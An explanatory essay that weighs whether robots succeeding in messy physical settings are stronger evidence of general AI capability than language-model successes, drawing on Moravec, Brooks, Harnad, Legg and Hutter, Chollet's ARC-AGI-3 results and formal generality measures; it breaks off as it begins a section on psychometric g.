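# Is Success in Messy Physical Environments Evidence of General Capability in AI?

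## The claim and the background needed to judge it

AI systems now succeed at two very different kinds of work. Large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, answer questions in law, medicine, history and mathematics, and write working software. Robots with learned controllers tidy rooms and make beds, sometimes in houses they were not trained in. Researchers disagree about which kind of success is stronger evidence of general capability.

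Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly the ability to match people across most kinds of task. In *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, Tan and Jaiswal (2023) predict that most discerning researchers will not accept a claim of AGI until the system has successfully run a robot in live, uncontrolled settings for a long time. Brown University's *Elephants Don’t Write Sonnets* makes the related complaint that language models, though fluent, still lack something profound.

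Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*. They write, "We have artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*), and they mean language models. In a summary of the commentary for the University of California, Johnson describes a ladder of evidence that starts with literacy and adequate conversation, goes on to olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and ends with revolutionary scientific discoveries. On this account, language models already meet the first two levels, and no level requires manipulating physical objects.

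A system's generality is how evenly its success spreads across different kinds of task, and its capability is how difficult the tasks it can do are. A chess program is very capable but has almost no generality. Homes and streets are messy environments, meaning that a system sees only part of them, they change on their own, mistakes in them have consequences, and nobody arranged them to suit the system. Some messy environments are also adversarial, which means they contain opponents who adapt to make the system fail.

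### Three claims that people run together

Arguments about robots and intelligence tend to slide between three claims:

- The necessity claim: nothing can be intelligent without a body.
- The sufficiency claim: whatever copes with the physical world is, for that reason, generally intelligent.
- The evidence claim: coping with the physical world makes it more likely that a system is general, and perhaps does so more than success in language.

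The comparison between the bed-maker and the question-answerer concerns only the evidence claim, which can be true even if the other two are false. A cough is evidence of a cold, although some people have colds without coughing and others cough because of dust. The evidence claim also doesn't follow from the necessity claim. Even if every generally intelligent system had to have a body, robot vacuum cleaners have bodies too, so having one, or using one tolerably well, might still be very weak evidence of general intelligence.

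Tan and Jaiswal's essay slides from the claim that AGI needs a body to the claim that physical performance is the best evidence of AGI. They first argue that language leaves out most of the world's detail. The sentence "pork belly can be eaten", for example, omits cooking, cleanliness, religion and allergies. They add that even an abstract planner cannot find a feasible route without knowing about headroom and how much weight a floor will bear. They then reason that, since AGI needs a body and no agreed test for it exists, the most convincing demonstration will be a physical one. They support this by elimination. Neither superhuman chess nor broad book knowledge has convinced people that AGI has arrived, and written tests of common sense would convince only some, so they conclude that real-world performance must be the truer measure.

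The failure of three tests does not show that a fourth works. The proposed demonstration is of a system that continually learns and performs a broad range of tasks over an extended period. Much of its force as evidence comes from that breadth. A system that learned a broad range of unrelated software jobs would also be impressive, so finding out what the physical world adds would require comparing physical and software demonstrations of equal breadth.

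Tan and Jaiswal offer one direct argument for the evidence claim. They think daily life can require any human ability at any moment because the real world is random, fast and unrepeatable. If they are right, narrow systems should fail there, but whether they do is an empirical question.

### Moravec's paradox

Much of the intuition in favour of robots goes back to the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) observed that computers reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers fairly easily, while engineers find it difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution. The sensory and motor parts of the brain hold a billion years of experience in how to survive, whereas abstract thought, "the thinnest veneer of human thought", is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and works only because the older machinery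 supports it. On this view, a robot that makes a bed has done something harder than a system that answers questions.

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, keeps the outline of this explanation but argues that a skill's age is not enough to make it hard to automate, since basic communication is old too and computers communicate with each other far faster than people do. Getting better at the skill must also have greatly improved survival and reproduction. Evolution could not have written the skills directly into the genes. Erdil puts the human genome at about 400 megabytes and the brain at something like 100 terabytes (100 trillion synapses at one byte each), so the genes have room for little more than an architecture, a way of learning and some basic instincts. Evolution instead tuned how well a brain learns to see and move. Skills that evolution has tuned this heavily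 vary little from person to person, and people judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers exceed the rest, so chess looks hard and muscle control looks easy. Erdil expected the abstract parts of mathematics, along with software engineering, to be automated before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons.

Others doubt that there is a paradox to explain. Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, points out that nobody has ever tested it. A test would take a sample of all tasks and plot their difficulty for people against their difficulty for machines. Researchers instead remember the tasks they find interesting, where people and machines differ, and forget the many that are easy for both (noughts and crosses, measuring the brightness of an image) or hard for both (predicting stock prices or hit songs). Leaving out those two groups produces a negative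 correlation whatever the true relationship is. He adds that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning made it much easier around 2012. *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* argues, more mildly, that human and machine difficulty are poorly aligned rather than opposite. Erdil would dispute even this. He thinks difficulty ought to correlate because brains and artificial networks work on similar principles, but that the peculiar priorities of natural selection hide the correlation.

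This dispute matters less to the evidence claim than one might expect, because the paradox is about difficulty. If making a bed is very hard, then a robot that makes one has shown capability. Concluding that the capability is general requires another premise, and the evolutionary story could support either that premise or its opposite. Moravec argues that reasoning rests on sensorimotor knowledge, so a machine with that knowledge might be close to having many other abilities. In Erdil's account, evolution refined a set of algorithms and matching hardware, such as eyes and ears, for a few ancient tasks. Motor skill might then be among the most specialised human abilities, and a robot that acquired it might have acquired little else. Only Erdil's account can accommodate the counterexample of communication.

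### Brooks and the argument from perception and action

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist then at MIT, built a research programme on a similar reading of evolution. He opposed classical AI, which treated intelligence as the manipulation of symbols. According to *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (Deitke, Batra, Bisk and colleagues, 2022), the first researchers in embodied AI argued that real surroundings violate classical AI's assumptions of clean inputs, clean outputs and a static world. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), Brooks proposed the physical grounding hypothesis instead, which holds that an intelligent system must have its representations grounded in the physical world through sensors and motors. On this view, a robot needs little internal modelling because "the world is its own best model", as long as the robot senses the world properly and often enough.

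Brooks supported this with a timetable. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, the first vertebrates about 550 million years ago, people in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago, and writing less than 5,000 years ago. Sensing and moving took nearly all of that time to evolve, so Brooks concluded that they must be the hard part, and that language, expertise and reason must be "rather simple" once sensing and moving are in place. He saw that the timetable could also suggest that engineers should start with symbols, because progress sped up once symbols arrived. He replied that mobile robots based on symbols performed worse than robots like his.

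Two of the paper's robots, Tom and Jerry, were toy cars, each with four infrared sensors that reported only whether something was near. Their program had three layers. The lowest steered away from obstacles or stopped the car, the next made it wander, and the top one made it follow anything that moved. The program fitted on one chip of 256 logic gates. The cars chased moving objects but kept a short distance from them. Brooks stresses that such behaviour looks goal-directed although the parts that produce it have no goals.

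This is a problem for anyone who wants to infer general capability from success in the physical world. Tom and Jerry dealt with real obstacles and moving objects, at speed, with very little onboard computation. Saying that a machine copes with the physical world is therefore a very incomplete description of its achievement unless we also say what it had to do there.

Events since 1990 have not followed Brooks's timetable either. Language models reached expert level in many subjects without first learning to get around a room, although a defender of Brooks could reply that they learned from text written by people who had. Brooks (2025), in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, argues that current humanoid robots will not become dexterous despite the hundreds of millions, or perhaps billions, of dollars that investors are spending on their training. *Embodied AI in Machine Learning*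 (2025) argues that robots powered by today's language and vision models are only weakly embodied and inherit some of classical AI's problems. If so, a success by such a robot would do little to support Brooks's theory of intelligence, whatever it showed about the robot's own abilities.

Etzioni (1993), in *Intelligence without Robots*, objected to Brooks that robotics is "neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research". This objection is about where to do research, and it leaves open whether success in messy physical environments is evidence of general capability. Etzioni proposed working instead on software agents in real operating systems and databases. These agents also had to plan with incomplete information and mix planning with acting, so a file system has some of what makes a kitchen messy.

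### Symbol grounding and the call for embodied AI

A different worry is about meaning. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every entry leads only to more entries, so the learner never finds out what any word means. A machine that only manipulates symbols is in the same position, and whatever meaning its output has comes from the people who read it. The machine lacks grounding, which is the link between symbols and the things outside language that they refer to.

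In Harnad's remedy, the system first forms analogue copies of its sensory input, then learns which features reliably distinguish a category such as horses. The names of these categories become its basic symbols, which it can combine to describe new categories. Someone who can identify horses and stripes, and who learns that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could recognise a zebra at first sight.

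Harnad claims less than people often cite this paper as showing, which is that the way to reach intelligence is through robots. In his footnotes he says that grounding is strictly a problem for modelling the mind, and that AI in general can ignore it wherever symbols alone are enough, though he suspects that grounding would bring gains in robotics and machine vision. He also sets motor skill aside, remarking that large parts of it may not be cognitive. His Total Turing Test comes closest to the claim that physical success is evidence of general capability, but a machine passes only if it matches people both in conversation and in dealing with objects, so a robot that can make beds but not converse would fail, as would a text-only model.

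Researchers disagree about whether the symbol grounding problem applies to language models at all. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Mollo and Millière (2023) note that Harnad was criticizing only symbolic AI, while the philosopher John Searle's related criticism also covered neural networks. They argue that models trained only on text can have internal states that refer to things beyond language.

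In *A Call for Embodied AI*, Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024) argue that training leaves language models static. In their view, the models do not keep learning from experience and do not care about truth the way a creature must when its survival depends on it. They cite a 1963 experiment in which two kittens received the same visual input from a carousel, but only the one that controlled its own movement developed normal vision. An embodied agent, they say, needs perception, action, memory and learning, all working in a loop with its surroundings.

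The kitten experiment is good evidence that action matters for how a mammal's vision develops, but weaker evidence about machines. Paolo and colleagues also call for less than their title suggests, because they count as embodied anything that perceives, interacts with, learns from and so adapts to its environment. Their example is a router in a telecommunications network, and they even place social media recommendation systems nearer to embodiment than language models are. Their argument therefore supports interaction, and it gives no reason to favour a bed-making robot over a software agent that acts, remembers and learns. They also admit that the field has no formal definition of generalisation, and they note that going from driving a car to driving a bus is different from going from walking to swimming.

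### Intelligence with grounding and no body

Ma and Narayanan (2026) try to separate these ideas in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*. They define intelligence as having four properties (motivation, prediction, an understanding of causality, and learning from experience) and ask whether each one needs a body.

Motivation requires a way to rank states of the world as better or worse. Symbols alone cannot provide that ranking, so motivation requires grounding in something outside them. Prediction does not require grounding, as language models show. Understanding causes requires an agent to act and observe what changes in an environment with consistent rules, but that environment can be digital. Learning from experience requires values, and therefore grounding, as well as a method of improvement. Reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) has already provided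 such a method in chess, Go and other settings that don't involve a body. None of the four requires a body, so neither does intelligence. As an illustration, they imagine a language model on a server, with files as its memory and the internet as its environment, that must earn a given sum of money by a deadline. It sells code fixes, compares its returns and shifts its effort accordingly.

The imagined agent relies on a cooperative human to transfer money and pass identity checks, though the human acts only on its instructions. The conclusion depends more on the definition than on this help. Ma and Narayanan extract their four properties from five published definitions, and none of the four concerns physical skill. Adding one that did would change the answer, and they concede that other readings of the terms could change it too.

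They answer the objection that physical intuition needs a body by saying that intelligence is mastery of one's environment, and that an agent in a digital environment has no use for physical intuition. This is in tension with one of their five source definitions, from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which describes intelligence as achieving goals "in a wide range of environments". A reader who takes "wide range" to include physical environments such as kitchens will think the digital agent is missing something. That disagreement is about which tasks count towards generality, so arguments about grounding won't settle it.

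Ma and Narayanan have a decent case against the necessity claim, given their definition, but they say little about the evidence claim. They accept that AI will probably arise first from embodiment and that bodily experience may be the only practical way to acquire physical intuition. They also call embodiment "sufficient" for intelligence, which is hard to reconcile with their definition of embodiment as presence in physical space, or with the Tom and Jerry example.

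### Terms for reading robot results

Embodiment ordinarily means sensing and acting through a physical body. Robotics papers also use the word for the particular robot body, so "a new embodiment" may just mean a different arm. A few other terms appear in almost every robot study, and how much a result shows often depends on them.

A policy is the rule or network that turns what a robot senses into its next action. The bed-making robot's policy takes in camera images and joint positions, outputs a small movement, and repeats the process a moment later. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is trained on robot data to map camera images and an instruction such as "make the bed" to robot movements.

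Zero-shot means done without training or examples for that particular task, place or body, and researchers have to specify which. A robot that makes a bed in a new house after training on thousands of other beds is zero-shot only for the place. In-context learning means improving from examples or experience in the input without changing the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. Transfer means that ability gained in one task, domain or body carries over to another.

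The control interface is how a model commands a robot. Interfaces range from those where the model sets the torque at each joint to those where it gives something like a spoken instruction, such as "pick up the pillow", and a separate trained controller carries it out. When a general-purpose model with no robot-specific fine-tuning controls a robot, how much credit the model deserves depends on which interface it used.

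### When a result counts as evidence

A result supports generality only so far as a narrow system would have been less likely to produce it. The likelihood ratio expresses this as a number:

likelihood ratio = P(result, if the system is general) ÷ P(result, if the system is narrow)

Here P stands for probability. A ratio of 1 gives no reason to change one's opinion. A ratio above 1 supports generality, more strongly the higher it is, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against generality.

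The strength of the evidence depends mostly on how likely a narrow system would be to achieve the same result. That narrow system has to be a realistic one, built for the same job with the data and engineering the robot's makers had. If they recorded demonstrations in hundreds of bedrooms, a narrow bed-making system would probably manage one more bedroom, so success there, though useful, would be weak evidence of generality. If nobody had ever shown the robot a bed, a narrow system would be much less likely to succeed, and the same result would be stronger evidence. Similarly, a language model's high exam score is weak evidence if the questions were in the training text, and stronger evidence if they were new and came from unrelated subjects.

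The ratio also shows why the necessity claim doesn't establish the evidence claim. Even if every general system were certain to cope with a house, the numerator would only be 1, and the strength of the evidence would still depend on how often narrow systems cope with houses. Failure also needs careful interpretation. A general system with clumsy hands or slow reactions would drop the sheet too, so a dropped sheet may be better evidence about the system's hands or reactions than about its general capability.

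Anyone judging a particular result should therefore first settle what "general" means and how physical tasks count towards it, because Ma and Narayanan's critics and defenders could agree on every fact about a robot and still disagree about that. The next step is to establish what the environment required and whether a narrow system could have met those requirements. The judge can then ask what was new to the system, how much robot data it had learned from and which control interface it used, and ask the same questions about the language model's results. Evidence of transfer, from language to robots or from robots to anything else, comes next, and only then is it worth estimating a likelihood ratio. The implications for the risk that AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend should come last, because they depend on which kind of generality the evidence supports.

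## Formal measures of generality and how they count physical tasks

Several researchers have proposed formal measures of generality that could in principle be calculated. Among the best known, one measures success across all possible environments, another measures how efficiently a system learns, and a third measures how evenly a system covers tasks up to some level of difficulty. None of the three gives physical tasks special weight, but each involves a choice that can make those tasks count for more or less.

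### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter's phrase about achieving goals in a wide range of environments, which Ma and Narayanan took as one of their source definitions, comes with an equation. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, picture an agent and an environment that take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, then sees the coins and earns a reward if it guessed correctly. Almost any game, test or job fits this pattern. The agent's score is

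Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is never more than 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, called the reference machine.

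There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler environments, those with shorter programs. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment whose program is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. They justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. Under this weighting, agents that prefer simple explanations will do better on average.

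An environment's weight depends on its complexity, not its difficulty. An environment with intricate rules that gives full reward whatever the agent does is trivially easy, but it would still get very little weight because it is complex.

Legg and Hutter's measure allows any sensors and actuators, so an agent gets no credit just for having a body. A simulated kitchen, with its cloth, friction and liquids, would presumably need a long program, so it would get almost no weight compared with very simple games. The same goes for a simulated conversation with a lawyer. A bed-making robot and a question-answering system could therefore both score badly if they failed at simple abstract games. Legg and Hutter think the chess computer Deep Blue would score below a program that just keeps a table of which actions have brought reward, because Deep Blue can only play chess. They even wonder whether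 people would score very highly, since much of the human brain is specialised for handling input from human senses.

The equation also leaves out the time and computation an agent needs to choose each action, which matter a great deal in a real kitchen. The environment stays the same until the agent acts, so an agent that needed a week to work out how to catch a falling glass would score as well as one that worked it out in time.

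Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes a practical test hard to build. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions across many environments but does not accept Occam's razor as a reason for giving simpler ones more weight.

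The choice of reference machine is a bigger problem. A program's length depends on its language. Switching languages changes the length by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a translator, which is harmless for many purposes. In Legg and Hutter's equation, however, the length is in an exponent, so this change multiplies or divides an environment's weight, possibly by an enormous factor. They admit that switching machines can change which of two agents scores higher, but they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

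Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the effect can be as large as one likes and called the measure "entirely subjective". Suppose that the first action in some environment determines whether an agent gets full reward forever or none at all. The rules permit a weighting that puts 99.9% of the total on this single environment. An agent that starts with the rewarded action then scores above 0.999, and any other agent scores below 0.001, however cleverly it acts afterwards. With constructions of this kind, Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine, can score close to the minimum on another, and that a policy of doing nothing can score close to the maximum.

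These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter say they should count as unnatural. But nobody has found a principled way to identify the natural ones. If we require that a machine be easy to translate into some standard machine, we still have to choose the standard.

The choice of reference machine doesn't have to be contrived to affect the comparison between robots and language models. Kitchens would have shorter programs, and so count for more, on a machine with built-in commands for solid objects and gravity, while text would gain the same advantage on a machine with built-in grammar. Universal intelligence is a useful definition to think with, but it doesn't determine how much physical tasks should count.

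### Learning efficiency and the discount for experience

François Chollet, an AI researcher, objects to measuring intelligence by skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that developers can produce skill by building in the solution or by supplying unlimited training data. He imagines a lookup table that matches each situation to the most similar one stored. With enough stored situations, the table could play any video game well, but it would still be almost useless for anything new. OpenAI Five, a system that beat top players at the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years' worth of play, but within days of its public release, non-champion players found ways to beat it reliably.

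Chollet instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skill across some scope of tasks, accounting for how much generalisation the tasks demand. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice on unfamiliar tasks, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled. By this measure, a robot that makes beds and a language model that passes exams both get less credit the more similar material they were trained on.

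Chollet also rejects a single scale covering all possible environments, and compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well tend to swim and throw well too, so it makes sense to speak of general fitness, but even the fittest person could not survive on Venus. He thinks human thought is general in the same limited way, so the only scope we can usefully measure is the range of tasks that matter to people.

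Chollet's formal definitions allow a response to be a robot's motor command, but his proposals for testing leave out bodily skill. He divides innate human knowledge into knowledge of one's own body, including reflexes, knowledge of how to learn, and knowledge of the outside world. He sets the first kind aside as "too specific to be of interest", unless someone wants to build an artificial human body. He thinks a fair test should assume only a basic grasp of objects, agents, small numbers and geometry, and should avoid anything that depends on fast reactions, where machines have an unfair advantage.

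These exclusions are meant to make comparisons of learning fair, and they are not evidence that motor skill has little to do with intelligence. Chollet himself cites robotics as a field where designers cannot foresee every problem and so have to aim for flexibility. The definition is also open to doubt. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by the word reduces to it.

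### ARC-AGI-3 and the two scores of GPT-6 Astra

The current test in Chollet's tradition is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys and, in some games, click on a cell. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them finished.

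The score depends on how many actions the player uses. If a typical successful human needed h actions to complete a level on a first attempt and the AI needed a, the AI scores (h/a)² on that level, with a limit on the extra credit for using fewer actions than the human. An AI that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 scores 1%. Later levels count more. The formula was inspired by a robot navigation measure that gives credit for both reaching the destination and taking a short route.

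Despite this ancestry, the foundation deliberately removed most of what makes a robot's work physical. An ARC-AGI-3 game may include gravity and bouncing, but only as rules to infer. The small set of controls keeps the difficulty in the game's logic. As in a home or on a street, the player faces an unfamiliar environment where wasted actions hurt performance, but the game doesn't change until the player acts, so reflexes don't matter.

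When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best frontier model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Later that year, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one called the Provider Adapter. A harness is the software that passes information between a model and its task. With the standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories.

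The two headline scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons, so it is better to compare the harnesses at the same setting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At low effort, Astra scores 17.5% with the standard harness and 98.0% with the Provider Adapter, which differ in what the model can carry over between moves. Extra reasoning usually helps a great deal with the standard harness and makes almost no difference with the Provider Adapter. Astra could probably work out nearly all of the games, and lost most of its points on the standard harness because it kept losing its earlier reasoning between moves. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the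 human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

ARC Prize originally allowed no harness on its official leaderboard, arguing that a future AGI would not need outside help tailored to a task. A result from Duke University supported this concern. Researchers there built a harness while looking at a few of the public games, and it raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize now reports scores from both of its own harnesses. It uses the standard one to compare companies' models under identical conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it.

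The Duke harness contained human insight into how to play. Preserving a model's own reasoning adds no such insight, and the people who set the baseline also kept their memories between moves. The 99.9% therefore looks like the fairer comparison with people. Neither figure measures the model alone, though, because even the standard harness supplies notes. Without any memory between moves, a network would have to rediscover the rules each time. A score always measures a model together with some arrangement for memory and action, so it matters whether that arrangement contains part of the solution. The same is true of a robot's control interface.

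External tools are a clearer case. In another setup, called PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run code, and for one maze game it wrote programs to find routes, handle combat and predict patrol movements. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize credits those results to the model and its tools combined.

The high score reflects efficiency relative to people, and *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) points out that this is a fact about behaviour. Two players can take equally few actions without having formed the same idea of the rules. The score counts only actions within the game, whereas Chollet's definition also adjusts for earlier experience. The foundation believes that the training of frontier models densely covered its two previous tests, whether or not anyone intended this. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used those tests' code for colours without being told it.

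To limit this problem, the foundation keeps 110 of the 135 new games private and made them unlike the public ones. Academic researchers usually have to use the 25 public games, as *Schema* (2026) does, although the foundation considers those easier and unfit for measuring progress. Astra's scores are better evidence because they come from the 55 games set aside for testing commercial models.

ARC Prize calls Astra a step change but does not call it AGI, since the games have fixed rules and fixed goals. The result matters to the argument about robots mainly because Astra explored unfamiliar places and worked out what to do there without a body, and people often think a system needs a body to demonstrate those abilities. Astra's robot results are separate evidence.

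### Even coverage up to a level of difficulty

In *I.G.*, Hernández-Orallo (2018) proposes measuring capability and generality separately. Because an agent with limited resources cannot succeed at every task, he defines generality as success at all tasks up to some level of difficulty. Generality in this sense is a property of one individual, unlike the g factor, which describes a population of test-takers.

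The calculation needs a difficulty function, which is a rule that gives each task a number h for how hard it is. Let ψ(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty h that the system solves. Then:

- Capability: Ψ = ∫ψ(h)dh
- Moment: M = ∫hψ(h)dh
- Spread: S = √(2M − Ψ²)
- Generality: 1/S

Capability, Ψ, is the area under the curve of success against difficulty. The curve's moment is larger when the same amount of success lies among harder tasks. For a given capability, the smallest possible moment is Ψ²/2, reached when the system solves everything up to difficulty Ψ and nothing beyond it. Spread is then 0 and generality is infinite. Failing easy tasks while solving hard ones increases spread and lowers generality. A weak system, such as a toy assistant that does every very easy task and nothing else, can therefore have infinite generality.

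In 2021, he and several colleagues rescaled generality to run from −1 to +1 so they could compare tests with different difficulty scales. A system gets +1 if its successes are all at the easy end and −1 if they are all at the hard end. It gets 0 if its success rate is the same at every difficulty. They calculated scores for people, animals and machines.

On 23 mazes, 496 people had an average generality score of 0.31. About 13% scored below zero, which means that their failures fell disproportionately on the easier mazes. On letter series like those in IQ tests, 48 people averaged 0.45. Two simple programs that looked for arithmetic progressions did very well overall and solved some hard series, but were less general than most of the people because they failed on easy series with other kinds of pattern.

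The team also compared how well people, macaques and six neural networks recognised objects in distorted pictures. People were both the most capable and the most general. On the easiest pictures, people and macaques were right more than 60% of the time at every level of difficulty, and none of the networks were. Ten rats that had to remember up to 72 smells mostly scored close to zero for generality, because their success depended only slightly on the number of smells.

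People tended to be more general than the other animals and the machines, with some exceptions. In one test made of simple interactive environments, for example, the machines were more general than the people. In most of the tests, greater capability did not come at the expense of generality. These results are weak evidence about how a modern language model or a bed-making robot would compare, because the machines of 2021 were much narrower than today's language models and the tests measured thinking and perception.

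### How the difficulty function decides the verdict

Physical tasks have no special weight in this measure either. Their weight depends on how difficult the judge considers them and on what share of the tasks at each difficulty are physical.

An invented example shows how much turns on difficulty. Imagine a model that solves every text task and no motor task, with difficulty running from 0 to 10. Suppose that difficulty means human effort. Most people find folding a towel easier than analysing a contract, so let motor tasks fill the range from 0 to 5 and text tasks the range from 5 to 10. The model's success rate is then 0 in the lower half and 1 in the upper half:

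Ψ = 10 − 5 = 5

M = (10² − 5²)/2 = 37.5

S = √(2 × 37.5 − 5²) = √50 ≈ 7.07

Generality is 1/7.07, or about 0.14, which is the lowest possible for a system with this capability on this scale.

If difficulty instead means the computation or data that a machine needs, the order reverses by Moravec's paradox, so text tasks fill 0 to 5 and motor tasks fill 5 to 10. Capability is still 5, but M falls to 12.5 and S becomes √(25 − 25) = 0. Generality is now unlimited, although the model and its results haven't changed.

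In a middle case, half the tasks at every level of difficulty are text tasks and half are motor tasks, so the model succeeds half the time at each level.

| Invented case | Capability Ψ | Moment M | Spread S | Generality 1/S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text tasks are the harder half | 5 | 37.5 | 7.07 | 0.14 |
| Text and motor tasks evenly mixed | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Text tasks are the easier half | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | unlimited |

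The middle case also shows that a model can look more general simply because the test contains fewer physical tasks. If nine in ten tasks at each difficulty were text tasks, capability would rise to 9, spread would fall to 3 and generality would rise to 0.33.

The results are reversed for a robot that solves every motor task and no text task. It is perfectly general if difficulty is measured by human effort, but as specialised as possible if difficulty is measured by machine effort. This is a problem for anyone who uses Moravec's paradox to argue that robots show more generality. The argument depends on motor tasks being hard for machines, and on that scale a robot with only motor skills fails all the easy tasks.

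Real data show the same dependence, though less dramatically. The 2021 work included 419 programs that identify iris species from flower measurements. The most general program was a type of decision tree when the difficulty function counted how many of a flower's closest matches belonged to other species. When the function instead counted how many steps a decision tree needed to classify the flower, the most general program was a support vector machine, a different kind of classifier.

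Hernández-Orallo writes that a difficulty function could be based on human performance, the results of a population of AI systems, features of the task such as its number of parts, or the resources needed to solve it. In games, it can be based on the opponent's strength, which would also suit adversarial environments. He leans toward a computational definition that combines the length of the shortest solution with the logarithm of its running time. A version of this idea predicted fairly well which letter series people would find hard. This definition brings back the problem of the reference machine, but in a milder form, because changing machines now shifts the difficulty scale by a limited amount instead of multiplying the weights. It is also hard to apply to a physical task such as making a bed, because nobody knows the shortest program that does it.

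Human effort is a sensible measure for judging whether a system could stand in for a person, since it exposes failures at things almost anyone can do. But it builds the priorities of human evolution into the scale, so people will tend to look general on it. Machine effort has a different bias. Text tasks may seem to need less effort partly because people have already written so much down, while recordings of hands folding sheets are scarce. The scale would also shift as robot companies collected more data, even if the tasks stayed the same.

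One way to choose between difficulty scales is by how well they help with prediction. If a system is highly general on some scale, its success at one task is good reason to expect success at all the easier ones. Ranking tasks by human effort fails this test badly for the invented text model, whose success with contracts is no guide to how it would do with towels. Ranking them by machine effort works perfectly, but only because the example put every text task below every motor task. Real motor tasks are not all harder for machines than text tasks. Brooks's toy cars needed very little computation to avoid obstacles, while some problems in mathematics remain unsolved. Real tasks are probably closer to the even mix, where neither the text model nor the robot looks very general. Anyone who wants to claim more for either of them should first defend a difficulty function, preferably one chosen before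 seeing the results.

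## Psychometric measures and the place of motor skill

For more than a century, psychologists have studied general intelligence in people by asking whether those who do well on one mental test also do well on others. This approach does not use a difficulty function. Several recent proposals for measuring AI borrow from this work, but they differ on whether motor skill should count.

### How psychologists infer general ability

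*Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* recounts that Charles Spearman, starting from children's school grades, noticed that children who were good at one mental task tended to be good at the rest. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold and have found it in many cultures. Spearman attributed it to a single general factor, now known as the g factor, or g.

Researchers identify g through factor analysis. They give the same tests to many people, calculate how strongly each pair of tests correlates, and look for one hidden variable, or factor, that accounts for as much of the correlation as possible. A test's correlation with this factor is its loading, and the square of the loading is the share of the test's variance that the factor explains.

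*Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* applies this to about 27,000 people in a British health study. Ignoring a minus sign on a test where low scores are good, the four tests had loadings of 0.55, 0.63, 0.53 and 0.79. The average of their squares is

(0.55² + 0.63² + 0.53² + 0.79²) / 4 ≈ 0.40

so g explained 40% of the variance. The researchers also calculated a first principal component, a similar statistic that does not separate what the tests share from what is peculiar to each. That one explained 55%. Comparisons between studies can therefore mislead if one uses factors and the other uses components.

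The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory arranges the results of many such analyses in a hierarchy with g at the top. The next level contains broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallised knowledge (what a person has learned), and the lowest contains narrow abilities, such as induction and associative memory.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes psychometric g, a regularity in test scores, from psychological g, a single mental capacity that would cause the regularity. Some theories explain the regularity without such a capacity. For example, test scores might correlate because the tests draw on overlapping mental processes, or because abilities help one another to develop.

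### Why g is not breadth

In either sense, g describes how members of a population differ, not how many kinds of things one member can do.

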